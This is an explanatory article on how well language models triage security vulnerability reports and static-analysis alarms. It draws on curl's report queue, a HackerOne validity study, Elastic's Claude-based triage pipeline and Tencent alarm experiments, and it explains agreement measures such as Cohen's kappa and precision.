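# Language models as reviewers of security findings: agreement with experts, self-preference and the reliability of their critiques

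## What does reviewing a security finding involve, and how is agreement measured?

A security finding is a claim that a piece of software has a flaw an attacker could use. Before anyone fixes the flaw, someone has to decide whether the claim is true, whether it matters and how soon to act on it. Security teams call this first review *triage*. For decades, people did this work, either the *maintainers* responsible for the software or analysts at a company that handles reports for them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of it. A model in this role is a *model reviewer*. Research on models that grade all kinds of work often uses the term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model).

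Researchers usually test a model reviewer by giving it reports that human experts have already judged and counting how often its decisions match theirs. The usefulness of this count depends on what the experts were deciding and how many of the reports were valid.

### One report, five decisions

In an invented example, a small web application lets people keep photographs in private albums. A stranger writes to its maintainers that any user can open anyone else's private album by changing the number in the page's address. The report's steps are to create two accounts, make a private album with one and note its number, then log in with the other and type that number into the address bar. The stranger rates the flaw Critical and attaches a screenshot.

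The maintainers first check whether the flaw is real. One of them installs the current version on a test machine and follows the reported steps, which is called *reproduction*. If the album opens, the claim holds up, but if it doesn't, the flaw may still be real, because the stranger may have used an older version or a different setting. The screenshot is weak evidence because it would look the same if the album's owner had shared it on purpose.

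The reviewer must also judge whether a finding is in scope, because a program can behave exactly as a report describes and still have no vulnerability. If the manual warns that every user can see an album unless its owner ticks a box, the stranger has found documented behaviour. It may be a poor design, and the maintainers may change it as they would any ordinary bug. Mature projects build up long lists of such exclusions, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and code library for moving data over the internet, publish theirs. They do not count as vulnerabilities small memory leaks, most crashes that a hostile server can cause, or faults that appear only when a programmer uses the library against its documentation. They also exclude test code and experimental features that are off by default, and they close reports of Low or Medium severity that affect only releases more than three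 years old. A reviewer who reads code fluently but does not know this list will misjudge many curl reports.

The maintainers also check whether they already know about the flaw. They can't rely on wording, because two people may describe the same missing permission check quite differently if one found it through albums and the other through comments. Duplicates were once rare in some places, but Willy Tarreau, a developer who follows the Linux kernel's security list, wrote that the list now gets them daily because different people run similar tools over the same code (message reproduced in Willison, 2026).

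Severity takes more judgement. The attacker in the album case needs an account, but accounts are free. Album numbers run in sequence, so they are easy to guess. The attacker can view pictures but cannot change or delete them, or take over the server. Most maintainers would rate this flaw below Critical. Many organisations express severity through the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of defined facts about a flaw, such as whether the attacker must log in, into a score from 0 to 10. In the standard, a score of 0 is None, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10 is Critical.

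curl uses the same four words without the numbers, because its team considers CVSS a broken system and finds a choice among four levels hard enough. In its policy, a Low flaw is one that is truly hard or unlikely to trigger. A Medium flaw is easier to trigger but usually needs something else to go wrong before it becomes serious. High means real-world impact without much difficulty for the attacker. Critical is for flaws that let a remote attacker with no login take over a system in a common configuration, without any action by the user.

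Last, the maintainers weigh the evidence. In his guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, asks for a short opening paragraph in the reporter's own words, a stand-alone script that triggers the problem, the affected versions and, if possible, a patch. For the albums, a twenty-line script that creates two accounts and fetches the forbidden page would be more useful than ten pages of argument, because the maintainers can run it. But a working script proves only that something happens, and whether it is a vulnerability still depends on scope. The album report could be real, new and well documented and still be out of scope.

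### Where the flood came from

Many reports reach maintainers through a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for valid findings. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd host these programmes and often do the first sorting. Payment usually rises with severity, as Stenberg says it did under curl's old process, so reporters have a reason to rate their own findings high.

curl offers an unusually open view of what happened next, because the project publishes every report it receives, valid or not, once it has dealt with it. The team is small. Stenberg, in *curl 8.23.0*, counts six people who assess reports as of October 2026, and the same six run the project. In May 2026 they were receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg, in *The pressure*. For the whole of July they accepted none, a holiday that Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced as a rest from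 the load.

Between April 2019 and January 31, 2026, curl's bug bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost its sponsors more than 100,000 dollars. For years, a little over 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed this mainly on "AI slop", text that a model had written and the sender had not checked, but also on worse work by human reporters, some of whom acted in bad faith. Some of the AI-written reports were entirely made up and described flaws in functions that did not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one of these in detail. In one week of December 2025, the curl team received twelve submissions through HackerOne and confirmed none of them (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, December 20, 2025), although a few good reports arrived by other routes.

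On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying for security reports in the hope that this would stop the made-up ones. It did, but the volume of reports recovered in March, and the new reports were mostly good. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. The confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI help. Ending the payments cannot explain all of this, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Elasticsearch Python client, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. The AI tools had also improved in the meantime.

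The number of reports has varied since then, and fabricated ones have not entirely stopped. Few reports arrived in mid-August, but curl still banned one sender whom an AI tool had "grossly misled", according to Stenberg's letter of August 14, 2026. Three weeks later, his letter of September 5 described an extensive queue. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as during the entire bug bounty program.

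The reports that now fill the queue are harder to sort than slop. Stenberg's October slides describe the typical submission as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security". The reporter, or the reporter's model, has found a real bug and mistaken it for a vulnerability. The curl team labels such reports "just a bug", and they made up about 43% of its vulnerability reports earlier in 2026.

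A more extreme case came on November 5, when OSS Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source code with its models, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as just bugs, and found that three were not even bugs. The team judged the remaining one to be exactly backwards, because its proposed patch would have introduced the weakness the report warned about. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to use the word vulnerability. The team still had reason to review the whole batch, since in September the same scanner had led an Anthropic employee to a flaw through which a hostile server could, under narrow conditions, run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg ranks that flaw among curl's worst in a long time.

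Kara Sprague, the chief executive of HackerOne, makes a similar distinction. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague says that AI is good at finding familiar kinds of bug at scale, while people are better at judging what a flaw means for the organisation that has it. HackerOne sells access to human researchers, so Sprague has a commercial interest in this view, but figures from curl, which has no such interest, also support it.

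Models are being used to review security reports because writing a report now takes almost no effort, while reviewing one is still slow. The curl team spends hours to days on each report. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, who helped to build Bugcrowd, relays figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue: submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and fallen to 24%. Even at 24%, these reports take about 2,400 hours a month to review, which is the full working time of about fifteen people. Reports to the Linux kernel's list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in roughly two years, and the maintainers cannot ignore them because most of the recent ones are correct.

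A model can review a report in seconds, which makes it attractive as a first reviewer, but some of its mistakes do more harm than others. Ellis estimates that passing an invalid report to a person (a false acceptance) wastes about an hour. Dismissing a valid report (a false rejection) means the bug is missed. It may also drive away the researcher who sent it, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. Bugcrowd and others therefore designed their queues to avoid false rejections, even if that meant accepting many invalid reports. This policy worked while plausible but wrong reports were scarce.

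### What a model reviewer does

Model reviewers come in several designs, and a result for one may not hold for another.

The simplest way for a model to review findings is to score them one at a time. The model receives a report with written criteria and returns a verdict, such as valid or invalid, or a number, such as a severity from 0 to 10. This suits a queue in which reports arrive one at a time. Because the model works only from the text, a false report may look much like a true one if both are written confidently.

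Alternatively, the model compares two reports and picks the more serious or the more credible one. With enough of these comparisons, maintainers can rank the reports and decide which to read first. The top report may still be invalid, because the ranking only shows how the reports compare with each other.

Researchers who build tests often use a third design, in which the model compares a report with a known answer. They already know that the photo program lacks a permission check, and they ask the model only whether the report describes that flaw. The same design also works for spotting duplicates. This task is much easier than triage because someone else has already established the facts, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could have recognised the flaw unaided.

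Finally, the model can work as an *agent*, a program that takes actions as well as producing text. It opens the source code, finds the function that loads an album, looks for the missing check, starts a test copy of the program and runs the reporter's steps. It can then record whether the album opened, instead of only giving an opinion based on the report's text.

A reviewer with access to the code can still misjudge whether a finding counts as a security problem. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's model Mythos used it to scan curl. Copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session inspected the source again for every candidate before recording it. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the curl team agreed with one after some hours of work and rated it Low severity. Three of the others described limitations that curl's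 documentation already states, and the last was just a bug. The second inspection evidently checked whether the code behaved as claimed, but missed that curl does not treat most of this behaviour as a security problem.

### Counting agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when one rater hasn't read the reports. Suppose maintainers have judged 100 reports and found 86 valid, so the *base rate* of validity is 86%. A reviewer that accepts every report unread would have 86% agreement with the maintainers.

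Precision and recall, calculated separately for each class, reveal this failure. *Precision* is the share of items the reviewer assigned to a class that belong there. *Recall* is the share of items belonging to a class that the reviewer assigned to it. On valid reports, the accept-everything reviewer has 86% precision and 100% recall. On invalid reports, its recall is zero and its precision is undefined, because it never rejected anything. In triage, low recall on invalid reports means many false acceptances, and low recall on valid reports means many false rejections. A study that reports precision and recall only for the valid class can hide a reviewer's inability to reject invalid reports.

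*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compresses the comparison into one number by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall proportions of yes and no but assigned the answers at random. The maintainers say "valid" 86% of the time and the accept-everything reviewer says it 100% of the time, so by chance they agree on "valid" in 0.86 × 1 = 0.86 of cases and on "invalid" in 0.14 × 0 = 0. That makes pₑ = 0.86. The observed agreement is also 0.86, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

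A second reviewer accepts 80 of the 86 valid reports and rejects 6 of the 14 invalid ones, which again comes to 86 matches. It says "valid" 88 times, so pₑ = 0.86 × 0.88 + 0.14 × 0.12, or about 0.77, and kappa is about 0.38. The two reviewers have the same percentage agreement, even though the first is useless. The second is still not ready to work alone, because six of the twelve reports it rejects describe real flaws.

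Kappa also depends on the base rate. A reviewer that correctly judges 90% of valid reports and 90% of invalid ones has a kappa of 0.80 on a set that is half valid and 0.66 on the 86% set. In a queue like curl's in 2025, with perhaps 5% of reports real, its kappa falls to 0.43, although its skill has not changed. Rejecting everything in that queue would give 95% agreement. The reviewer's precision, the share of the reports it accepts that are valid, falls even more, from 98% on the 86% set to 32% in the 5% queue. A kappa or precision measured on one company's reports therefore does not carry over to another's, and the base rate needs to be reported with it.

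The wording of the decision matters just as much. OSS Scanner's 45 findings for curl have a precision of 11% (5 of 45) if each is counted as a verdict of "vulnerability", but 91% (41 of 45) if each is counted as a verdict of "there is a real fault here". Neither figure measures recall, since nobody knows how many flaws the scanner missed.

All these measures treat the human decision, the *reference label*, as the truth, but that label can change. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of April 18, the curl team confirmed a vulnerability one Friday in April 2026, then withdrew the confirmation and called it just a bug. By the autumn the team had also raised its threshold for a Low severity rating, so a report rated Low in spring might have received no rating in November. A model whose answers matched the spring labels would then look too severe, even though it had not changed. The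 best protection is to have two experts label the same reports independently. Their agreement with each other shows how much agreement could reasonably be expected from a model.

Severity needs one more tool, because its levels have an order. Calling a Low flaw Critical is a worse error than calling it Medium, and ordinary kappa counts both simply as misses. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with distance:

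weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

On a four-level scale, linear weights set the penalty at 1/3 for an error of one level, 2/3 for two and 1 for three. Quadratic weights square those values, so the penalty for a one-level error is 1/9.

Some studies instead report how often the model's rating is within one level of the expert's. With only four levels, this is a very lenient measure. Ten of the sixteen possible pairs of ratings are within one level of each other, so random ratings would pass 62.5% of the time if every pair were equally likely. A reviewer that always answers Medium fails only on Critical flaws, which are scarce in most queues. Suppose experts rate a hundred flaws as 40 Low, 40 Medium, 15 High and 5 Critical. One poor reviewer rates every flaw Medium. Another rates every flaw one level too high, except the Critical flaws, which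 it rates Critical because there is no higher level.

| Reviewer | Exact match | Within one level | Kappa | Weighted kappa, linear | Weighted kappa, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Medium | 40% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One level too high | 5% | 100% | −0.23 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The second row also shows that a weighted kappa is close to meaningless unless its weights are reported. Depending on the weights, agreement in the same hundred ratings appears worse than chance, weak or fairly good. Kappa can also be high under quadratic weights even when one rater consistently scores higher than the other.

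A one-level difference in severity can matter a good deal. Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled Low and Medium flaws in public and kept High and Critical ones private until a fix is ready, so a High flaw that a reviewer marks Medium could become public before users are protected. The lenient standard, which accepts a one-level difference, can miss most disagreements, as it does in the OSS Scanner batch. The scanner rated one finding Medium and 44 Low. The curl team lowered the Medium to Low, agreed with four of the Lows and changed the other 40 to None. If None counts as a level, all 45 of the scanner's ratings were within one level of the maintainers' ratings, but only four matched exactly.

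## Can models tell valid security reports from invalid ones?

The largest public test of this question used bug bounty reports that companies had already judged. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 reports published on HackerOne, of which the organisations that received them had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. They set aside a random fifth of the reports (1,989) as a test set and gave each one to GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model at the time, and to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a short prompt, they told each model to act as an expert reviewer and answer 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. The models had only the text and could not run the software, watch a video or ask the reporter a question.

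GPT-5 matched the human decision on 82.2% of the reports, while accepting every report would have matched it on about 86%. GPT-5 correctly accepted 91.2% of the valid reports but rejected only 27.5% of the invalid ones. In the test set, it rejected about 77 of the 280 invalid reports and about 150 valid ones, so about two thirds of its rejections were wrong.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected | Rejections that were correct | Kappa |
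|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 86% | 100% | 0% | none made | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 91.2% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek | 78.9% | 84.6% | 43.9% | 31.9% | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 88.1% | 95.6% | 42.5% | 61.0% | 0.44 |

The kappas are calculated from the rates Zheng and colleagues published. DeepSeek's kappa was slightly higher than GPT-5's, despite its lower accuracy, because it rejected reports more often.

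RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, did best of the three and was the only one to beat the accept-everything reviewer. Unlike GPT-5, it had been given examples of what HackerOne's customers accept, because the researchers trained it further on the other 7,953 reports. They split the reports at random, so its training data probably included other reports to the same companies, and its score is little evidence of how well it would do with a company new to it.

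Zheng and colleagues traced most of the errors to two kinds of report. Some described what looked like a vulnerability but was outside the company's scope. Others had very little text because the reporter had put the evidence in a screenshot or video. One report with both problems used a short note and an image to show that a website revealed the full path of a file on its server. The reviewer closed it as "Informative" because the site was out of scope. HackerOne uses that label for reports that contain useful information but need no security action, and the researchers instructed the models to count these reports as invalid. A model that called this report valid would therefore have been marked wrong, even though the problem was real.

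The published reports also include a larger share of valid findings than HackerOne's working queue. In the study, 86% were valid, while about 25% of findings on the platform in spring 2026 turned out to be exploitable, according to TechIntelPro's *HackerOne introduces h1 Validation*. If GPT-5 kept the same error rates in a queue of 1,000 reports with 250 valid ones, it would pass 228 valid and 544 invalid reports to the team, and its accuracy would fall to 43%. The team would read 772 reports instead of 1,000 but would miss 22 real flaws.

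Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models relied on how the reports were written. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, a 2026 survey, points out that clear, well-organised reports used to come mostly from people who had done careful work, but that anyone can now produce them. Some of the HackerOne reports date from years before chatbots, so a reviewer that judges by style would probably do worse on today's reports than it did in this test.

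### How consistent were the human decisions?

Zheng and colleagues also found 259 pairs of reports that described the same kind of flaw in very similar words but had different outcomes. The reporter with the higher HackerOne reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs and the worse outcome in 25%. In the rest, the two reporters had equal reputation scores. Among the reports that the researchers' RoBERTa model would have rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% when the reporter's reputation was in the upper half and 31% when it was in the lower half.

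The researchers' explanation is that reviewers are more lenient with people they trust. This is plausible, but people with high reputation scores may also send better reports, since HackerOne calculates reputation from past outcomes, adding 7 points for a resolved report and subtracting 10 for spam. The paper's main example is also ambiguous. Two people sent nearly identical reports of clickjacking, a trick that gets users to click on a hidden page. Palo Alto Software accepted the one from a reporter with a score of 8,342. Kubernetes, an open-source project, closed the one from a reporter with a score of 44, saying that an attacker could not use the flaw to change anything sensitive. The decisions may have differed because of the software rather than the reporters' reputations.

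If reviewers favour well-known reporters, a model given only the text of a report cannot fully match the reviewers' decisions, and 100% agreement would be the wrong target. A model trained on those decisions might also learn the preference, because experienced reporters write in recognisable ways.

### What does a reviewer need to know about the software?

Many of GPT-5's mistakes involved facts that the reports did not contain. Zheng and colleagues tried supplying them for one category, information disclosure, in which a system reveals something it should keep private. They began with each company's scope list, which names the websites and programs it accepts reports about. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 69.9% because it rejected many more valid reports and caught only a few more invalid ones. Scope lists don't include the reasons a report about a listed website might still be invalid.

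The researchers had more success with a *taxonomy*, a sorted list of the reasons reviewers had rejected earlier reports, such as that a version number was already public or that a password existed only for testing. For each new report, their software retrieved up to three similar past reports and gave GPT-5 the outcome of each, with the company's reason for any rejection. GPT-5 then caught 85.6% of the invalid reports, up from 29.3%, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Its kappa rose from about 0.17 to about 0.63. Adding the scope list to the taxonomy lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 80.3%.

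This is a large gain for a model that had not changed. Some of it came from precedent, however, because the software retrieved only reports similar enough to describe essentially the same issue. In the paper's case study, it retrieved the report that the new one cited. A triage team can search its own archive in the same way, but this helps less with a flaw unlike any the team has seen.

Past decisions are useful because they record what the software's owners intend it to do. Elastic, which makes search and security software, gives several examples in *Agents vs. agents* (Kakavas, 2026). Some Elastic products fetch data from any web address an administrator enters. Reporters often call this server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. Elastic counts it as a flaw only if someone bypasses a security control or can trigger the requests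 without the proper rights. It also treats a single request that crashes a server as a valid bug, but considers a flood of thousands of requests out of scope. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports it receives describe such a flood.

A reviewer also needs a *threat model*, an account of who might attack the software, what access they start with and what they should not be able to do. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* gives the example of a command-line tool built to run whatever script its user supplies. A way to inject commands into that tool may be a bug, but it gives attackers no new abilities, since they can already run any command.

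GitHub's security researchers built a system in which a model first notes what each part of a program is for and who can reach it. The model then suggests possible flaws, and a new session audits each suggestion against those notes. Using models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series on more than 40 code repositories, the system produced 1,003 suggestions and kept 139, or 91 after the team removed duplicates. People checked all 91 and couldn't reproduce 20 (22%). The audit was right about how the code behaved in the other 71 (78%), but people judged 52 of those (57% of the 91) too minor and only 19 (21%) worth reporting. GitHub did not publish a check of the suggestions that the audit rejected, so the number of real flaws among them is unknown.

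The GitHub team later added a filter that removed about half of the minor issues, but it also marked as minor a couple of borderline flaws that the team had reported. The team's other false alarms were not made up, and many depended on something outside the code, such as a browser's built-in protection.

Some local knowledge never appears in code or documentation. In the interview with Zorz, HackerOne's chief executive mentions refund processes that customers can abuse and approvals they can bypass. To recognise a flaw in a refund process, a reviewer has to know how the business expects refunds to work. Nitu, in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, argues from experience at the software company Splunk that a better model does not provide this kind of judgement. That is partly true. A stronger model with access to the code and manuals can work out a good deal, as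 GitHub's system did, but it has no access to decisions that nobody wrote down, and even written rules go out of date.

### How does Elastic's system work?

Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Elastic responded with a triage system built on Claude. The system costs about $2 per report, and a person makes the final decision.

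HackerOne's own AI looks at each report first, and only those it marks for validation go on to Elastic's system. There, Claude works through eight stages:

1. Summarise the claim, including the product, the version, the type of flaw and the supposed impact.
2. Decide whether the report describes a security flaw or a misunderstanding of the product.
3. Identify a realistic attacker, the access that person would already have and what the flaw would add to it.
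4. Check that Elastic maintains the product and still supports the version.
5. Score the severity with CVSS.
6. Work out whether an automatic reproduction is possible and what setup it would need.
7. Recommend reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information.
8. Reread the analysis for bias and for conflicts with decisions on similar past reports.

Elastic considers the third stage the most important. Under its rules, a flaw adds very little if the attack requires administrator rights and an administrator can already do the same thing through an ordinary menu. The system also uses Elastic's past acceptance rate for each category of report, and requires stronger evidence in categories with a low rate. By Elastic's account, these rules and rates improved accuracy more than any other change. They could also make the system more likely to reject an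 unusual but real flaw in a category where most reports are invalid.

After the eight stages, a separate Claude process challenges the result. It reads the original report and produces its own assessment, including a severity score, before it receives the first analysis. It then agrees, adjusts some details or disagrees. If it disagrees, the system stops and sends both assessments to an engineer. In Elastic's tests, this review caught a problem in roughly 15% of cases, often because the first analysis had inflated the severity or missed one of the company's rules.

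If the analysis recommends reproduction, a second temporary machine installs the relevant Elastic products and carries out the reporter's steps. Because these steps may be hostile, the test container has no internet access and the whole machine shuts down after 30 minutes. About half of the attempts confirm the finding. The others fail, often because the reporter had tested an old version, or show that the product was behaving as intended. Elastic gives inconsistent figures for the share of reports that reach reproduction. In the text, it says that analysis rejects about 70% of reports and that about 40% of the rest go on to reproduction, which is about 12% of the total. In its cost table, the share is about 30%.

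The system then posts its analysis as a private comment on the report. An engineer reads it, decides what to do and replies to the reporter.

Elastic says that the system agreed with its engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. Staff had first tuned it on a sample of 300 past reports, in five rounds of running the system, studying every mistake and writing new rules. Accuracy on the sample rose from 75% to 84%, and precision from 52% to 68%. The team then ran the system on all 3,317 reports in the company's history and found problems that had not shown up in the sample. The system rejected too many valid reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run code in another user's browser, and accepted too many invalid reports of injection flaws. The team added examples from past reports and adjusted the thresholds for individual categories.

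Elastic does not say whether it kept the 764 reports separate from the ones it used for tuning. The two sets probably overlap, since it describes the 3,317 reports as its entire HackerOne history. If so, the 85% partly measures how well the rules fit cases the team had already studied, and the system would probably score lower on new reports.

Elastic has also not published how many reports in the sample were valid, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the system's 84% accuracy beats that of a system that rejects everything. The precision figure from the tuning sample allows a rough estimate of how many valid reports the system misses. Suppose it accepted 90 of the 300 reports, in line with the 30% that pass analysis. At 68% precision, 61 of those would be valid and 29 invalid. An accuracy of 84% means 48 mistakes in total, so the other 19 would be valid reports that the system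 rejected, nearly a quarter of all the valid ones. Kappa would be about 0.6, far better than GPT-5 managed from the text alone. The real numbers could be quite different.

When the post appeared in August 2026, the system had been handling new reports for several weeks. Elastic said the system's accuracy on those reports was the number that mattered, but had not yet published it.

### Are models better at judging alarms from software?

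Security teams also have to review findings from other software. A *static analyser* scans source code for possible bugs without running it, and most of its alarms are false. Sorting them is similar to triage, but each alarm points to a specific line of code and isn't written to persuade.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alarms from the advertising software of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Two rounds of human review had found 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms. The bugs were of three common types, including dividing by zero and reading past the end of a list. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-Coder. Newer models have since replaced all four.

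The models did badly with a plain prompt. Claude Opus 4 kept 83% of the real bugs but removed only 26% of the false alarms. Its accuracy was 40%, while dismissing every alarm would have scored 76%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 72%, which is consistent with GPT-5's gain from past HackerOne reports.

The best results came from LLM4PFA, a method that combines a model with static analysis. For example, if the analyser warns that a line might divide by zero, the method collects the conditions under which the program can reach that line. The model then looks up the relevant functions and works out whether the divisor could be zero there. If an earlier check always rules out zero, the alarm is false. With this method, the four models removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms. Kappa for Claude Opus 4 rose from about 0.05 with the plain prompt to about 0.80.

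The models also rejected some real bugs. Claude Opus 4 rejected 12% of the 105, or about 13, and GPT-4o rejected 25%, or about 26. Tencent expects a tool to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and none of the four models did. Du and colleagues therefore suggest that the method could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review, but not both. Each round takes a person about ten minutes per alarm, and the models' explanations cut that to about three, even though some contained errors. The models cost at most 12 cents per alarm.

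The test was probably easier than Tencent's daily work because the researchers left out alarms that reviewers could not settle and alarms with missing code. With those alarms included, they estimate that more than 90% are false. The models had more trouble with long functions that contained many conditions. Alarms that every method misjudged came from functions about 96 lines longer than average.

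*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, a system in which a model writes a small test program for each alarm but does not make the final decision. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of 160 false alarms and none of the 40 confirmed bugs. BugLens, an earlier system, leaves the decision to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it removed 127 of the false alarms but also 14 of the bugs. Part of that difference may come from the models. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, EVIDENT removed 78 false alarms, while BugLens removed only 28 and still lost four bugs. The GPT-5.5 result is encouraging, but a system that loses 7% of bugs on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of losing none out of 40.

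Security teams also receive alerts about possible attacks on their networks, and results on these vary widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 50 real and 50 false alerts and got 98 right, including all the false ones. So although it accepted most invalid HackerOne reports, it can reject false findings when given different evidence. But in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model that closed about 90% of false alerts also closed between a third and a half of those showing a real attack. This removed from the analysts' queue 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected.

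### Have researchers tested the models of late 2026?

No published study appears to have repeated the HackerOne test with the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may do much better than GPT-5 did, but their skill at other tasks doesn't establish that.

*VEX-Bench* (September 2026), which is suited to answering part of this question, tests whether agents can judge if a known flaw in a software component is exploitable in a product that uses it. Security experts wrote the answers by hand and did not put them online, so an agent can search the web for background but can't look up the solution. The researchers also removed the code's version history, which might have revealed a later fix.

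The most recent comparison of many models, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), tested a different task, finding missing permission checks like the one in the photo album example. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four code collections. Across 17 setups, 68% to 89% of the flaws that the models reported were real. Claude Opus 5 found the most, 38% of the 144, and the least successful model found 7%.

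These models were fairly reliable when they reported a flaw, but they missed so many that finding nothing was little evidence that the code was safe. The low recall may not carry over to triage, where the reviewer has an easier job because the report identifies where to look. Semgrep also found that the number of flaws GPT-5.6 Sol detected varied by a factor of 6.5 depending on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and context. This variation probably does carry over to triage. Semgrep sells its own harness and has an interest in this finding, but results in the HackerOne and Tencent studies also changed substantially when the same model was given different information.

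### What does each kind of mistake cost?

One way to weigh false acceptances against false rejections is to count how many false items each system rejects for every real one it rejects by mistake.

| System and model | Share of items that were real | False items removed | Real items lost | Removed per real item lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on HackerOne reports | 86% | 77 | 150 | 0.5 |
| Network alert filter in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | 57% | about 44 | 21 to 31 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
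| BugLens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 127 | 14 | 9 |
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 24% | 321 | 26 | 12 |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 308 | 13 | 24 |
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 | 20% | 102 | 0 | no losses |

The systems worked on different material, so the table is not a ranking. The ratio also depends on the share of reports that are valid. If only 25% of the reports in a queue were valid, GPT-5 with the same error rates would remove about nine invalid reports for each valid one it lost.

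The table implies that, at 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 saves Tencent roughly four to eight hours of work for every real bug it wrongly dismisses. That may be a good tradeoff for a bug that crashes a reporting tool once a year, but it's a bad one for a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff, because it counts a dismissed bug and a missed false alarm equally.

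A team can instruct a model to keep doubtful reports rather than dismiss them. *TianoForge* (2026), which sorts bug reports about firmware (the software that starts a computer), has its model call a report valid when in doubt. Nitu describes a stricter rule at Splunk, where the system needs positive proof, such as documentation showing that the product is meant to work that way, before it can call a report a duplicate or a false positive. Otherwise, the report stays open. Both rules reduce the risk of dismissing a real flaw but leave more work for people.

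Turning reports away can do harm even when no model makes the decision. In 2026, after receiving many AI-generated claims, Apple limited how many reports one researcher could have open at a time. According to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), the limit held up five reports from Bynario, a small company. One described a way to take full control of a Mac through screen sharing, an exploit worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple later contacted the company, and researchers could ask for a higher limit, so the report was delayed rather than lost. A less persistent reporter might have given up.

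### How much triage now runs without a person?

Bounty platforms already use models to sort incoming reports, although they say that people still make the important decisions. According to *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026), the company's agents automatically check each submission for noise, scope and duplicates. By default, they can't take sensitive actions, such as paying a bounty or changing a programme's scope, without human oversight. Closing a report is not among the examples given of sensitive actions. HackerOne says on its *Hai Triage* page that agents filter out duplicates and out-of-scope reports under expert oversight, and that human analysts verify and reproduce vulnerabilities with the agents' help.

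Elastic, for example, is a HackerOne customer. If HackerOne's AI wrongly holds back a valid report, that report never reaches Elastic's eight stages. Elastic says that a person makes the final decision on every report, but it does not explain how this works for reports that stop at HackerOne.

Bugcrowd makes the firmer promise that a member of its triage team reviews every automated submission by hand. It also says its model identifies critical vulnerabilities with 98% accuracy, but it gives no base rate, so the figure means little.

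The two platforms also differ in how they use reporters' reputations. Bugcrowd says it keeps information about reporters out of its models' training data, while HackerOne uses such information openly. According to Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave*, after report volume more than doubled in February 2026, HackerOne extended a routing system that takes each researcher's record into account. The system helps put experienced researchers ahead of new accounts that rely only on automated tools. This is a sensible way to handle an overloaded queue, but a newcomer who reports a serious flaw may have to wait. HackerOne says it also uses the data to look for promising new researchers.

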